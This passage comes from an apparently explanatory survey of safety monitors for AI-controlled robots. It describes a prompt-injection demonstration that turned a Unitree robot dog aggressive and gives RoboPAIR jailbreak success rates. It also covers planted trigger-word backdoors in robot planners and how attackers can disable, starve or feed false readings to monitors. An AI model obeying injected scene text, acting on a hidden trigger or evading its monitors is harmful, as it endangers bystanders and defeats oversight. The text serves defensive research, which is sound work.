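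Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that, in a demonstration at the Black Hat USA conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 made a four-legged Unitree Go2 behave aggressively using only input to its standard camera and microphone. The robot was running with two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model. The team did not break into the controller, steal credentials or change the firmware, so the attack left no trace of that kind.

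BT6 describes three kinds of failure. An outside instruction can make the robot move in ways that conflict with its task or safety requirements. The robot can follow an attacker's words instead of its operator's commands. And the robot may ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands because of what it heard or saw earlier. Shouting "stop" is therefore not a reliable way to halt a robot if the same model has to process the word. Antipov gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

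### Checking a plan against rules

If the task is wrong, the monitor has to examine the task. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present RoboGuard, which checks a language model's plan against safety rules and a map of the robot's surroundings. It works in five steps:

1. Before the robot starts work, the designer gives RoboGuard a description of the robot's actions and a few rules in plain language. In the tests there were three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
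2. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of places, the routes between them, and the objects and people in each. RoboGuard receives the updates.
3. A second language model applies each rule to the map and writes the result as a formula in temporal logic.
4. A conventional program joins the formulas with "and", then turns them into a state machine, which is a small diagram of safe and unsafe conditions.
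5. The program runs the plan through this state machine one action at a time. If the plan ends in a safe state, the robot may carry it out. If not, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that satisfies the formulas.

Suppose the map shows a corridor, an office, and a stairwell with a wet floor. From the rule about hazardous areas, the second model might write

always: not goto(stairwell)

Here is what happens if the robot's planner proposes a route through the stairwell:

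| Proposed action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| goto(corridor) | Safe |
| goto(stairwell) | Unsafe |
| goto(office) | Still unsafe, because no later action can undo the violation |

RoboGuard rejects this plan even though it ends in a harmless place.

The second model never receives the user's words, so a user can't use a prompt to make it drop a rule. Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the last step always gives a plan that satisfies the formulas, whatever the robot's planner proposed. The proof doesn't show that the formulas are correct or complete, so if the second model overlooks the wet floor, RoboGuard will approve the route.

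### How RoboGuard did in tests

The researchers used seven kinds of harmful request, including blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. They worded each one in ten ways and tried every version in three simulated settings, for a total of 210 trials per attack. The strongest attacks used RoboPAIR, a program that automatically rewrites a harmful request to get a robot's language model to accept it. The University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports that RoboPAIR jailbroke all three systems its designers tested, including a Go2.

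| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a ready-made template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on an unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, run against the guarded robot | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with a view of the map and of RoboGuard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The planner's own training led it to refuse nearly all plain requests but did little against prepared attacks. RoboGuard stopped most of those attacks. The bottom row matters most for security because a serious attacker will study the monitor. Its 5.2% rate means about 11 attacks succeeded in 210 trials. That is a good result for a monitor, but the rate is too high for the monitor to be the only safeguard on a robot that could knock a shelf onto someone.

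On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. Zero successes in 35 independent trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%, and these trials provide weaker evidence than that because the requests were variations on the same seven harms.

RoboGuard let the robot complete every safe task, in simulation and in the real building. The tests included only ten safe tasks, such as finding an object or inspecting a harmless area. A year of ordinary hospital work would be a much harder test for false alarms.

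The failures came from the second language model, which sometimes failed to write a suitable formula. In some trials, for example, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Letting the model reason in writing before it produced the formulas greatly reduced the failures. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time with this reasoning and 12.8% without it. The rate without reasoning rose to 25.7% when the researchers also made the model's output more random.

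### Planted triggers

Unlike a persuasive request, a hidden trigger has no effect on the model's behavior until it appears. *MuTRAP* (2025) demonstrates such attacks on the planner of a mobile service robot. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes an example in which the robot was asked to cut a plastic apple. When the request included a trigger word, the compromised model changed the last step of the plan, and the robot brought its plastic knife down on a model hand.

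Many robot companies don't train their own language models. In Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says they may use a model trained by a third party with more expertise or computing power, which makes the attack practical. Testing the model before buying it may not reveal the trigger, because a tester would have to try the right word. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes a trigger that can be even harder to find, because one part is in the text and the other is in the image, and neither has any effect alone.

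A monitor that checks the plan can detect that the robot is about to cut a hand without finding the trigger.

### A second model as judge

To catch malicious plans, the same group at Binghamton University built a monitor that uses a trusted language model instead of formal rules to judge whether each action is malicious. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) argue that formal rules take care and expert knowledge to write, and often don't carry over to a new setting.

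PROTEA first removes objects unrelated to the plan from the description of the room. For each action, the judging model receives the action, the present state of the room and the actions so far. If the model finds the action malicious, the robot stops. Otherwise, the model works out how the action would change the room, and PROTEA stores the new state and checks the next action.

This memory is meant to catch harm that the planner has spread over several steps. Throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot put someone's medicine in it earlier. In another example, the robot pours bleach into a cup, does some unrelated chores, and then serves coffee in the same cup.

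To test the monitor, Altaweel and colleagues made malicious versions of 750 harmless household plans by inserting harmful behaviours. They wrote 91 such behaviours by hand, covering fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, lost belongings and poisoning. In the hardest plans, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones.

The researchers compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the judging model reads the whole plan at once. Recall is the share of malicious plans the judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged plans that were malicious.

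| Judging model | Whole plan: recall | Whole plan: precision | PROTEA: recall | PROTEA: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

With these three models, the elaborate method was worse than the simple one. It did not catch noticeably more malicious plans, and it raised far more false alarms. When the judges assessed one action at a time, they rated a robot walking towards a rubbish bin as suspicious, and they classed throwing away clean towels as malicious when it was only wasteful.

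PROTEA did help three other models, which had missed many malicious plans when they read each plan all at once. Two of them, Mixtral-8x22B and Phi-4, had caught only about half. Altaweel and colleagues recommend choosing the method to suit the model. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may well do better with either method.

Precision depends on the share of plans that are malicious, and in a real home almost none will be. If half the test plans were malicious, Grok-3-mini's figures would mean it wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless plans with the simple method and 43% with PROTEA. At those rates, a household robot that made 20 harmless plans a day would stop needlessly once or twice a day with the simple method and eight or nine times with PROTEA.

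The test is also limited because the researchers put the harmful steps into the plans themselves, with a language model's help in placing some of them. They did not use plans from a compromised planner or from an attacker trying to fool the judge. PROTEA does protect the judge from trigger words in the user's request, because the judge never receives the request. But if the maker used the same compromised model as planner and judge, a trigger in the scene might affect both.

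### Reading the model's activations

A vision-language-action model has no written plan to check, but a monitor can read its activations, the numbers that each layer of its network produces as it computes the next movement. *SAFE* found that these activations look different when a robot is failing, and that they look similar across failures at different tasks. In one example, a robot dropped a pot halfway through its task, and the activations then moved into the region typical of failed runs.

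Their detector, also called SAFE, uses a small neural network trained on successful and failed runs. One version turns the activations at each moment into a number between 0 and 1 and adds these up:

score at time t = n₁ + n₂ + … + n_t

Even a successful run accumulates some score, so the threshold has to rise with time. The designers set it using conformal prediction, in which they record the scores of successful runs and choose a threshold that such runs rarely cross. If they allow an error rate of 5%, no more than about 1 in 20 successful runs should raise a false alarm.

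For example, suppose the threshold at step t is 1 + 0.2·t, and a healthy run adds 0.1 to the score per step. After ten steps the score is 1 and the threshold is 3. The robot then drops the pot, and each further step adds 0.8. At step 14 the score reaches 4.2, above the threshold of 3.8, so the monitor raises an alarm four steps after the accident.

The 5% figure holds only if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. The designers set the threshold on familiar tasks but tested the detector on new ones, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds.

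The researchers tested SAFE on three models, in simulation and on a real arm. The real arm did 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. The table gives average results from the simulations. Each figure is the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Method | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, adding up scores | 81% | 78% |
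| SAFE, using a network with memory | 82% | 77% |
| Distance from earlier successful and failed runs | 81% | 74% |
| LogpZO, a test for unfamiliar inputs | 80% | 71% |
| RND, another test for unfamiliar inputs | 75% | 66% |

SAFE is designed to detect failures rather than attacks, and its training labels record whether the robot completed the task. A hijacked robot that smoothly carries out the attacker's task would count as succeeding by that standard, so its failure score may stay low. To detect attacks, developers would have to train the detector on hijacked runs and test it on kinds of hijacking that were not in its training data. It might still miss a planted trigger, because an attacker who trains the model can also influence its activations.

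### Unfamiliar inputs

LogpZO and RND use a neural network to learn what activations look like in normal runs, then measure how unusual new activations are. For the comparison with SAFE, the researchers trained one network on successful runs and another on failed runs, and subtracted the failure network's score from the success network's score. Such tests appeal to security engineers because they don't require examples of the attack.

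General-purpose robots meet unfamiliar things all day, and *SAFE* argues that treating everything new as a failure is too restrictive for robots meant to take on new tasks. LogpZO and RND performed best in an earlier study of single-task robots, but their performance fell by about nine percentage points when they moved from familiar tasks to new ones.

An attack may look ordinary. A camera in a street constantly picks up printed signs, and a microphone in a hospital picks up people giving instructions. A test for unfamiliar inputs is probably most useful on a robot with one job in a fixed place, where a new sign on the wall is rare.

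### When the monitor reads the same sign

An attack that misleads a robot's planner may also mislead a monitor that takes in the same images and text. For example, a sign that causes the planner to classify a crowded roof as a safe place to land may cause the same error in a model that judges the plan from the same picture.

Ravichandran and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving their second model a map instead of the camera image. A sign can then mislead that model only if it causes a false entry in the map or if its text is copied there as a label. They concede that a badly compromised map would cause RoboGuard to fail, and that preventing this requires separate safeguards for the robot's perception. All the attacks in their tests came through the user's requests, not through text planted in the scene, so the 2.3% and 5.2% figures don't apply to attacks like those of BT6.

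A designer could fill the map from a sensor that can't read text, such as a laser scanner, which measures the same distance to a wall whatever is printed on it. With that sensor, the monitor could detect that something the size of a person is standing on the roof, but not that a bottle contains bleach.

### Large models and fast robots

Large models take time to answer, but Ravichandran and colleagues consider RoboGuard fast enough to run while the robot works, since each check needs one query and about 4,300 tokens, or pieces of text. They add that an attack takes more computation than a check, because the attackers needed 15 queries and 20,000 to 53,000 tokens. But RoboGuard has to repeat its check for every new plan, while an attacker needs to find a request that works only once.

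PROTEA makes up to two queries for every action, one to judge the action and one to update its record of the room. If each query took a second, checking a ten-step plan would take up to 20 seconds. That delay may be acceptable before a robot starts to clean the kitchen.

A plan that passes a check can become unsafe if the robot's surroundings change afterward. In one of RoboGuard's tests, the planner was told to find a person and run into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. When the robot found someone, RoboGuard wrote a new formula and blocked the approach. The robot keeps moving while RoboGuard writes the new formula, so a plan checker can't replace a simple, fast check that stops the robot when somebody is close.

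SAFE doesn't have this problem because it adds less than a millisecond, which is under 1% of the time two of the models need to compute their movements. It is this fast because it reuses numbers the robot's model has already computed. Some other methods have the model compute several alternative movements and check whether they agree. Computing ten movements made one model 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower.

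### Harms that nobody foresaw

Rules cover only the harms that their writers anticipated. RoboGuard addresses this by keeping its rules very general and leaving the details to the second model, which can apply "don't harm anyone" to a hammer even if no rule mentions hammers. PROTEA uses no rules. Both systems therefore rely on a language model's judgement, and tests of both show that this judgement is fallible.

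RoboGuard's three test rules might well allow a theft. An instruction such as "Take these medicines to the side entrance" doesn't invade anyone's privacy, injure anyone directly or lead the robot into a hazardous area. Altaweel and colleagues found that their judges were worst at detecting the loss of important belongings, such as keys, wallets and phones. Throwing something away is an ordinary chore, and whether it does harm depends on what the owner wanted, whereas pouring detergent into a coffee machine is wrong in almost any kitchen.

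Neither monitor can check whether a plan is what the owner wanted. RoboGuard withholds the user's words from its second model to protect that model from manipulation, and PROTEA's judge receives only the plan, the room and the list of possible actions. Either monitor can therefore approve a harmless-looking plan that the owner didn't ask for. A monitor could compare the plan with the owner's original request, but it would have to receive that request through a channel that a stranger can't influence by speaking or by displaying a printed sign.

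## How a monitor is protected from tampering

An intruder who finds a monitor on a robot will probably try to disable it before doing anything it could detect. The intruder can change its code, feed it false readings, keep it from running, block its alarm, delete its records, or open the robot's casing and rewire it. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), a survey of drone research, criticises the independent drone monitor R2U2 on these grounds and points out that a monitor without its own protection is a new security hole.

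### Where the monitor's code runs

The cheapest option is to run the monitor as a separate process on the robot's main computer. The operating system gives each process its own memory, so an attacker who takes over the speech program can't write directly to the monitor's memory. A container also restricts which files, devices and other processes a program can see. But all the containers on a computer share one operating system kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel controls every container. A container would not have stopped Laflamme, who had full privileges on the Unitree G1, from switching off a monitor.

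*Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* presents RV-TEE, a design that uses containers only to protect the monitor from malicious programs that lack administrator privileges. When the researchers added monitoring hooks, which report a program's function calls, to a program in a container, its running time rose by 0.02%. However, they tested a chat program, not a robot, and inserted pauses to imitate a person typing. The runs lasted about 13 and 20 seconds, presumably spent mostly waiting, so even much higher overhead might hardly have shown. The researchers expect more overhead if the program in the container uses a network or exchanges data with other processes, as robot programs constantly do.

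Stronger isolation requires hardware support. A trusted execution environment separates the monitor from ordinary software running on the same processor. A hardware security module is a separate device, such as a USB stick or a plug-in card, that stores keys and does cryptographic calculations. A designer can also give the monitor its own chip, with its own processor and memory.

| Place for the monitor | What an attacker has to break | Trusted computing base | Speed | Extra hardware |
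|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process or container | The operating system | The whole kernel, often millions of lines | Fast | None |
| Trusted execution environment | The secure software, or the hardware it shares with ordinary software | The secure software and the processor | Fast, since switching takes microseconds | None, if the processor has this feature |
| Hardware security module | The module | The module and its software, for whatever runs inside it | Slower, since every request has to travel to the module | A stick or card |
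| Separate chip | The chip's software, or its connections | The chip and its program | Works in parallel, but data has to reach it | A chip and wiring |

A security module usually has too little computing power to run a whole monitor, so RV-TEE leaves its monitor in the ordinary software and uses the module for keys and records. An intruder with full privileges can therefore stop the monitor but can't forge its earlier records.

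A separate chip gives the best isolation. RoboRebound, a system in which robots check one another, uses two trusted chips. But if such a chip gets all its data from the main computer, an attacker on that computer can still deceive it.

*Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* warns against moving as much software as possible into the trusted environment, because filling it with complicated programs would give it about as many weak points as the ordinary software has.

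Isolation also doesn't remove bugs in the monitor itself. An attacker who can send it data may find a reading that crashes it. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes how engineers reduced this risk for monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. A tool called CopilotVerifier proved that the monitors' C code was correct. The engineers relied on randomised tests to show that the monitors wouldn't crash or use too much time and memory. These tests are weaker evidence than a proof, especially against an attacker who searches for an input they missed.

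### Janus inside TrustZone

Janus, the monitor for industrial arms, runs in TrustZone, the trusted execution environment in many ARM processors. TrustZone divides the processor into a secure side and a normal side and assigns each memory address to one of them. A microcontroller also uses memory addresses to communicate with its sensors and timers, so a designer can reserve whole devices for the secure side.

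Longari and colleagues describe this cycle:

1. The controller starts on the secure side, which divides the memory, sensors and timers between the two sides.
2. The secure side sets a timer and hands the processor to the normal side.
3. The normal side runs the usual control code, which moves the arm.
4. When the timer runs out, it sends an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor suspend its current work. The processor switches to the secure side.
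5. The secure side calculates the residual and compares it with the threshold.
6. If the residual is below the threshold, the cycle continues from step 2. If not, the secure side stops the motors and halts, and somebody has to restart the controller.

The secure side has to start first, because malicious code on the normal side could otherwise claim the timer for itself.

Ordinary software, such as the control code, can't stop or delay the timer that triggers the check, because the timer belongs to the secure side. It also can't delay the check by keeping the processor busy with its own interrupts, because Janus gives interrupts from the normal side a lower priority.

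An ordinary process has no such protection, since it runs only when the operating system gives it a turn. *M2MON* (Khan, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a drone's system timer, which the operating system uses to share out processor time. The attacker slows the timer, so urgent tasks run late, and the drone becomes unstable and eventually crashes. A monitor that depended on the same timer would also run late.

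On a development board, Janus took 0.004 ms to switch to the secure side, 1.396 ms to do the check and 0.008 ms to switch back, for a total of 1.408 ms. Isolation accounts for less than 1% of that time, and the rest is arithmetic that the monitor would have to do wherever it ran. The test used code for a simulated arm with two joints, so a real arm with six would probably need longer on the same board.

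The joint controller has to wait during the check. If the controller runs once every 10 ms, Janus takes up 14% of the processor's time. At once every millisecond, the check doesn't fit into a cycle. Running the check only every tenth cycle would reduce the average load, but that tenth cycle would still be late, so the arm would need a faster processor. Checking less often also gives an attacker more time.

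### What the two sides share

The secure and normal sides of a processor take turns on the same hardware, which is a known weakness. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* reports practical attacks on Intel, AMD and ARM trusted environments. It attributes them to a design that favours fast switching over separate hardware.

For example, both sides may use the same cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When the secure code runs, it pushes some of the normal side's data out of the cache. An attacker on the normal side can measure which data has become slower to read and may be able to infer what the secure code was doing.

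Longari and colleagues are more optimistic about TrustZone. They write that all the flaws they know of are in vendors' software for the secure side or in systems built on TrustZone, not in the technology itself. A robot with flawed vendor software is still vulnerable, however.

Leaks through shared hardware are probably a greater danger to secret keys than to a motion monitor. An attacker who steals the attestation key can forge reports. One who learns the residual that Janus calculates can stay below the threshold more easily, but a large deviation still stops the arm unless the attacker changes the monitor's memory or keeps the monitor from running.

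### Monitors below the operating system

M2MON protects itself without TrustZone. A drone's operating system often runs in the processor's privileged mode, where it can do anything. M2MON runs in that mode instead and moves the operating system into the unprivileged mode, where the hardware blocks direct access to the sensors, motors and other devices. To read the barometer, the flight software has to go through M2MON, which checks the request against its rules and then carries it out.

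M2MON's design is close to Anderson's idea of a reference monitor, including his requirement that the mechanism be small. M2MON has 3,422 lines of code, excluding some code specific to the circuit board, while the drone's operating system has 3,114,206. Someone could read M2MON carefully in a few weeks. For speed, the routines that respond to interrupts still run in privileged mode, so the compiler adds instructions that keep them out of M2MON's memory. A mistake in that part of the compiler could expose the monitor.

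Khan and colleagues tested M2MON on a 3DR IRIS+, a commercial drone. Flight tasks took 8.85% longer on average with M2MON, or 16.59% longer with a firewall that checks device requests against their normal pattern. M2MON didn't cause any task to miss a deadline. The time per check grew quickly above 64 rules, and the researchers expect that machine learning would be too slow without an additional processor.

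The M2MON paper reports that the monitor defends against eight kinds of attack, although the evidence for one comes from earlier research. An attacker can't get around a fixed rule, such as "nobody may change the system timer after start-up", without giving up the attack. Statistical rules are weaker. When the researchers recorded radio commands and replayed them to the drone, M2MON detected replays longer than three seconds but missed those shorter than two. A drone flying at 10 metres per second could therefore travel almost 20 metres during an undetected replay.

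Another approach uses seL4, a verified microkernel. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) uses it to protect DATUM, a monitor that checks commands to a drone. DATUM can block a command to open the parachute while the drone is climbing, which standard flight software would accept. On an ordinary system, an attacker who takes over the network software could bypass DATUM. The researchers therefore put the network software in an seL4 partition, separate from DATUM and the flight software. Commands can cross between them only through shared memory.

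They measured the delay per message and the memory use with two popular flight programs:

| Set-up | ArduPilot: delay | ArduPilot: memory | PX4: delay | PX4: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux | 3.4 ms | 39 MB | 1.0 ms | 90 MB |
| With seL4 | 3.8 ms | 71 MB | 6.7 ms | 121 MB |
| With seL4 and DATUM | 4.1 ms | 85 MB | 6.9 ms | 135 MB |

With PX4, the isolation added 5.7 ms and the monitor only 0.25 ms. Amorim and colleagues attribute the isolation's delay to the way their partitions wait for data, and think a more careful version would be faster. DATUM recognised all three attacks they tried. They relied on seL4's proof for the isolation and don't report trying to break the isolation themselves. All the tests ran in a simulator on a powerful workstation, so the figures may differ on a drone's own computer. The design also assumes nobody has compromised the flight software itself.

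Yoon and Liu (*VirtualDrone*, 2017) had earlier built a quadcopter that used its processor's virtualisation features for a similar purpose. When the monitor detected a violation, the quadcopter switched to a trusted controller.

### False readings

A monitor with perfectly protected code still fails if its readings are false. Suppose it has to stop a robot that exceeds 0.5 metres per second. If the robot is moving at 3 metres per second but an attacker changes the speed reading to 0.3, the monitor does nothing because 0.3 is below the limit. Proving the code correct doesn't prevent this, because the code is already doing what it should.

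Wiring sensors directly to the microcontroller removes many opportunities to falsify a reading. In Janus, the position and current sensors are wired this way, and only the secure side can read them. The control code receives copies, which an intruder there can alter without changing the readings that the monitor uses. If the readings came through the main computer, TrustZone would protect the monitor's calculation but not the readings it depends on.

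*Ringmaster* (2026) applies this idea to a drone with a Raspberry Pi as its second computer. TrustZone protects the laser scanner, the program that plans the path, and the link to the autopilot. In one test, the drone changed course to avoid an obstacle that came into the scanner's view only during the flight, even with a hostile operating system on the Raspberry Pi. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes PROTC, which also uses TrustZone to protect a drone's sensors and other devices after an attacker has compromised the operating system.

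An attacker may also spoil a reading without forging it. The barometer on the drone that Khan and colleagues tested needs 10 ms to take a measurement. A read request during that time disrupts the measurement, and the drone then miscalculates its altitude. M2MON tracks the order of requests and treats a read at the wrong moment as an attack.

A protected sensor can still give a wrong reading. If someone holds a magnet next to a compass, the compass may send a correctly signed reading with the wrong heading. Janus has no defence against this because it assumes its sensors' readings are correct.

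### How many false readings a monitor can tolerate

Suppose several sensors measure the same joint angle, and those that haven't been tampered with are exact. With two sensors, one of them falsified by an attacker, the monitor can detect a disagreement but can't determine which reading is true. With three sensors and one false reading, the two true readings agree, so the monitor can identify the false one. With four sensors and two matching false readings, the readings are tied. To tolerate q false readings, the monitor needs at least 2q + 1 sensors.

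Al-Eryani (2026) proved a general version of this rule in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a study of mobile phone networks. His design, which would also suit a robot, has an untrusted controller, a verified fallback controller, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second when the system nears an unsafe state. The sensors may measure different things, and their readings can be combined over time using a model of the system.

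After any 2q measurement channels are removed, the remaining ones must still show whether the system is safe, where q is the number of channels an attacker can control. Otherwise, the attacker could hide the danger. For example, suppose the readings in a safe state and an unsafe state differ on only four channels. When the system is unsafe, an attacker who controls two of those channels can make them match the safe state. Two channels then indicate safety and two indicate danger, and the monitor can't tell which pair is false.

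If the measurements contain no noise, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor to keep the system safe without interrupting it when it is well within its limits. With noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer guarantees safety. The proof also assumes that the system follows linear equations, which only approximate the behavior of most robots.

Al-Eryani tested the attack on a model of six neighbouring radio cells. The model had eight measurement channels and could tolerate one false channel, but the attacker controlled two. A monitor that accepted the attacker's version of events never switched to the fallback, and the load reached 53 times the safe limit. Another monitor considered every state that could explain the readings and switched if any of them was too close to the limit. It kept the network safe, but the attacker could force it to switch at will. On a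 robot, this would let an attacker cause unnecessary stops.

Trusted channels make a monitor much harder to deceive. With three counters that the attacker couldn't influence, a monitor in the same kind of network could tolerate all six untrusted channels being false, rather than only two. This suggests that a robot's monitor would benefit more from a few well-chosen sensors wired directly to it than from many that report through the main computer. The number three applies only to that network, so an engineer would have to repeat the calculation for each robot.

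### Getting the alarm out

An alarm is useless if nothing acts on it. Khan and colleagues found that a drone's GPS module could warn the flight controller of suspected false signals, but the controller's software, ArduPilot, ignored the warnings. An intruder can also prevent a response deliberately. If the monitor sends its alarm to the operator through the robot's own Wi-Fi program, an intruder who controls that program can delete the message.

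M2MON first signals the flight software to run its normal emergency routine, such as flying home. This does little harm if the alarm is false. If the attack continues, M2MON sends an electrical pulse that opens a parachute. The code for the timer and the output pin is inside M2MON, so the flight software can't block the pulse. The researchers checked the pulse with an oscilloscope but didn't test it with a real parachute. Janus also acts by itself, stopping the motors from the secure side and never handing the processor back, so malicious control code can't restart them.

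Someone could still cut the monitor's wire, so a designer can treat a missing signal as an alarm. For example, a relay might supply power to the motors only while the monitor sends it a pulse every 50 ms, and cut the power after 150 ms without one. Cutting the wire or crashing the monitor would then stop the robot. So would a loose plug, and the design would be unsuitable for a drone, which falls when its motors lose power.

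### Records that show tampering

After an attack, the owner will want to know what happened, but an intruder with full control can edit the logs. A hash chain makes such changes visible. It uses the same kind of running hash as attestation:

h₁ = Hash(starting value, entry 1)

h₂ = Hash(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = Hash(h₂, entry 3)

If someone changes entry 2, h₂ changes, and so does h₃. An investigator who has the genuine h₃ can recalculate the chain and see that the result doesn't match. But anyone can calculate a hash, so an intruder could change entry 2 and then recalculate h₂ and h₃. The chain therefore helps only if the owner has a copy of the genuine h₃ somewhere the intruder can't reach.

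A secret key solves part of this problem. The monitor uses the key to calculate an authentication code for every entry, and nobody without the key can produce a valid code. But if the robot always uses the same key, an intruder can steal it and forge the whole log. The monitor should therefore replace the key after each entry and destroy the old one:

k₂ = Hash(k₁)

k₃ = Hash(k₂)

In practice nobody can run a good hash function backwards. An intruder who arrives after entry 2 finds k₃ and can forge entry 3 and everything after it, but can't recover k₁ or k₂. Entries made before the takeover therefore remain trustworthy, a property called forward integrity. The owner keeps k₁ in a safe place and can recalculate all the keys from it.

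RV-TEE gets forward integrity from SealFS, a file system for tamper-evident logs. SealFS uses a long random key that it consumes piece by piece:

1. Before the robot starts work, the security module generates the key, and the owner stores a copy elsewhere.
2. For each log entry, the module takes the next unused piece of the key and overwrites that piece in its storage with random data.
3. It calculates an authentication code from the piece, the entry, the name of the log, and the positions of the entry and the piece.
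4. It deletes the piece from memory and adds the code to a separate file.

To check the log, the owner recalculates every code with the stored copy of the key. The check fails if somebody has changed an entry, removed one or shortened the log.

The key can get long. If each entry uses 32 bytes of the key and the robot writes ten entries a second, the log uses up about 28 megabytes of key a day, or 10 gigabytes a year. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* mentions a newer version, SealFSv2, which needs less storage because it also derives new keys from old ones.

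Suppose an intruder breaks into a robot one afternoon:

| Time | What happens | Can the owner rely on the log entry? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The robot joins an unfamiliar wireless network, and the monitor logs this | Yes |
| 14:02:14 | The intruder gains full control | There may be no entry |
| 14:02:15 | The log records "all checks normal" | No, because the intruder may have written it |

The intruder can use the security module to give false entries valid codes, so the owner needs other evidence to work out where the trustworthy part of the log ends. The intruder can also delete the entire log. The owner will then know that someone tampered with it, but not what it contained.

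Such records are tamper-evident, not tamper-resistant, so tampering is discovered only when somebody checks them. The RV-TEE design suggests checking at regular intervals, after a certain number of entries, or whenever something looks suspicious. When the design was published, a prototype could monitor ROS messages, but the protected version for robots was unfinished.

### Opening the casing

Most of these protections assume that nobody has changed the hardware inside the robot. M2MON, for instance, doesn't enforce its rules until the drone has finished starting up, because checking every request made startup too slow. Khan and colleagues consider this safe because an attacker would need physical access to the drone to change the startup software. An attacker could get that access more easily to a delivery robot left on a pavement overnight than to a drone in a locked laboratory.

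*Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) contains a checklist for examining a robot's security. The examiner finds every panel that opens, looks for unprotected connectors behind it, and checks whether the ventilation holes are wide enough for someone to reach the connectors through them. The examiner then checks whether the owner would notice that somebody had reached inside the robot.

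| | Tamper switch | Seal or tamper-evident screw |
|---|---|---|
| When someone opens the casing | It sends an alert | It breaks or shows marks |
| When the owner finds out | At once, if the alert gets through | At the next inspection |
| Power | Needs a battery to work while the robot is off | Needs none |
| Main weakness | Someone may bypass the switch or block its alert | The robot can work in a compromised state until the inspection |

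If a technician inspects the seals once a month, a robot opened on a random day will run for about two weeks on average before anyone notices. That delay may be acceptable for an arm in a guarded factory, but a robot in a public place needs a tamper switch, preferably wired to the monitor and not to the main computer. It makes sense to use both seals and a switch, because a seal may reveal an intrusion that the switch missed.

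Mayoral Vilches and colleagues also recommend reading the robot's logs for signs of physical changes. If a robot switched off at two in the morning and restarted ten minutes later without one of its sensors, somebody should look inside it even if the seal appears intact. These logs need the same protection as the monitor's other records.

### Updating the monitor

A manufacturer could put the monitor in memory that nobody can change, which would stop attackers from replacing it but also prevent repairs. If a researcher found a message that crashed the monitor, every robot of that model would keep the flaw until someone replaced the chip. Most monitors therefore need a way to receive updates, which an attacker could also use to tamper with them.

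Mayoral Vilches and colleagues cite research that found SoftBank's Nao and Pepper robots could skip the signature check and install unsigned software. Khan and colleagues found that the Wi-Fi module in their drone didn't check whether an update had been altered, so an attacker on the network could install malicious software on it. The checklist therefore covers whether the maker signs its updates and whether the robot verifies the signature before installing them.

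A signature alone isn't enough, because an attacker can install an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw. A safer procedure also checks the version number:

1. The maker signs the new software together with its version number.
2. The protected part of the robot verifies the signature, using a key that ordinary software can't change.
3. It rejects any version older than the number it has stored.
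4. While the robot is stopped, it installs the new version next to the old one and restarts.
5. If the new version passes its tests, the protected part raises the stored number. If not, it returns to the old version.

The stored number must not change until the tests are over, or a faulty update would leave the robot with no version it could run. The robot should also stay still during the update, since nothing is monitoring it then.

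The software that controls the robot changes more often than the monitor should. Janus puts the control code on the normal side, where engineers can update it without changing the monitor. The maker can then keep the monitor's signing key offline and use it perhaps once a year. If the same key signed the controller and the monitor, anyone who stole it could replace both.

Settings are harder to protect because they have to change whenever the job does. A new gripper changes the arm's weight, so the monitor needs a new model of the arm. M2MON lets an owner add rules by typing a command while the drone is running, but its design relies on the owner having a secure connection. A designer can limit the damage from a stolen password by building a permitted range into the code. If the threshold can only be between 0.5 and 2 newton metres, an intruder can make the monitor less sensitive but can't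 set the threshold to 1,000.

The maker could require someone to press a button inside the casing before each update to the monitor's code. This keeps out remote attackers, but it is slow. If a company has 500 robots and each visit takes 15 minutes, one technician needs 125 hours, or about 16 working days. If the update fixes a security flaw, an attacker who knows about the flaw can still use it on robots that haven't been updated. For a large fleet, it may be better to allow remote updates that need signatures from two people, and keep the button for the few robots that could seriously hurt someone.

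## Robots that audit one another

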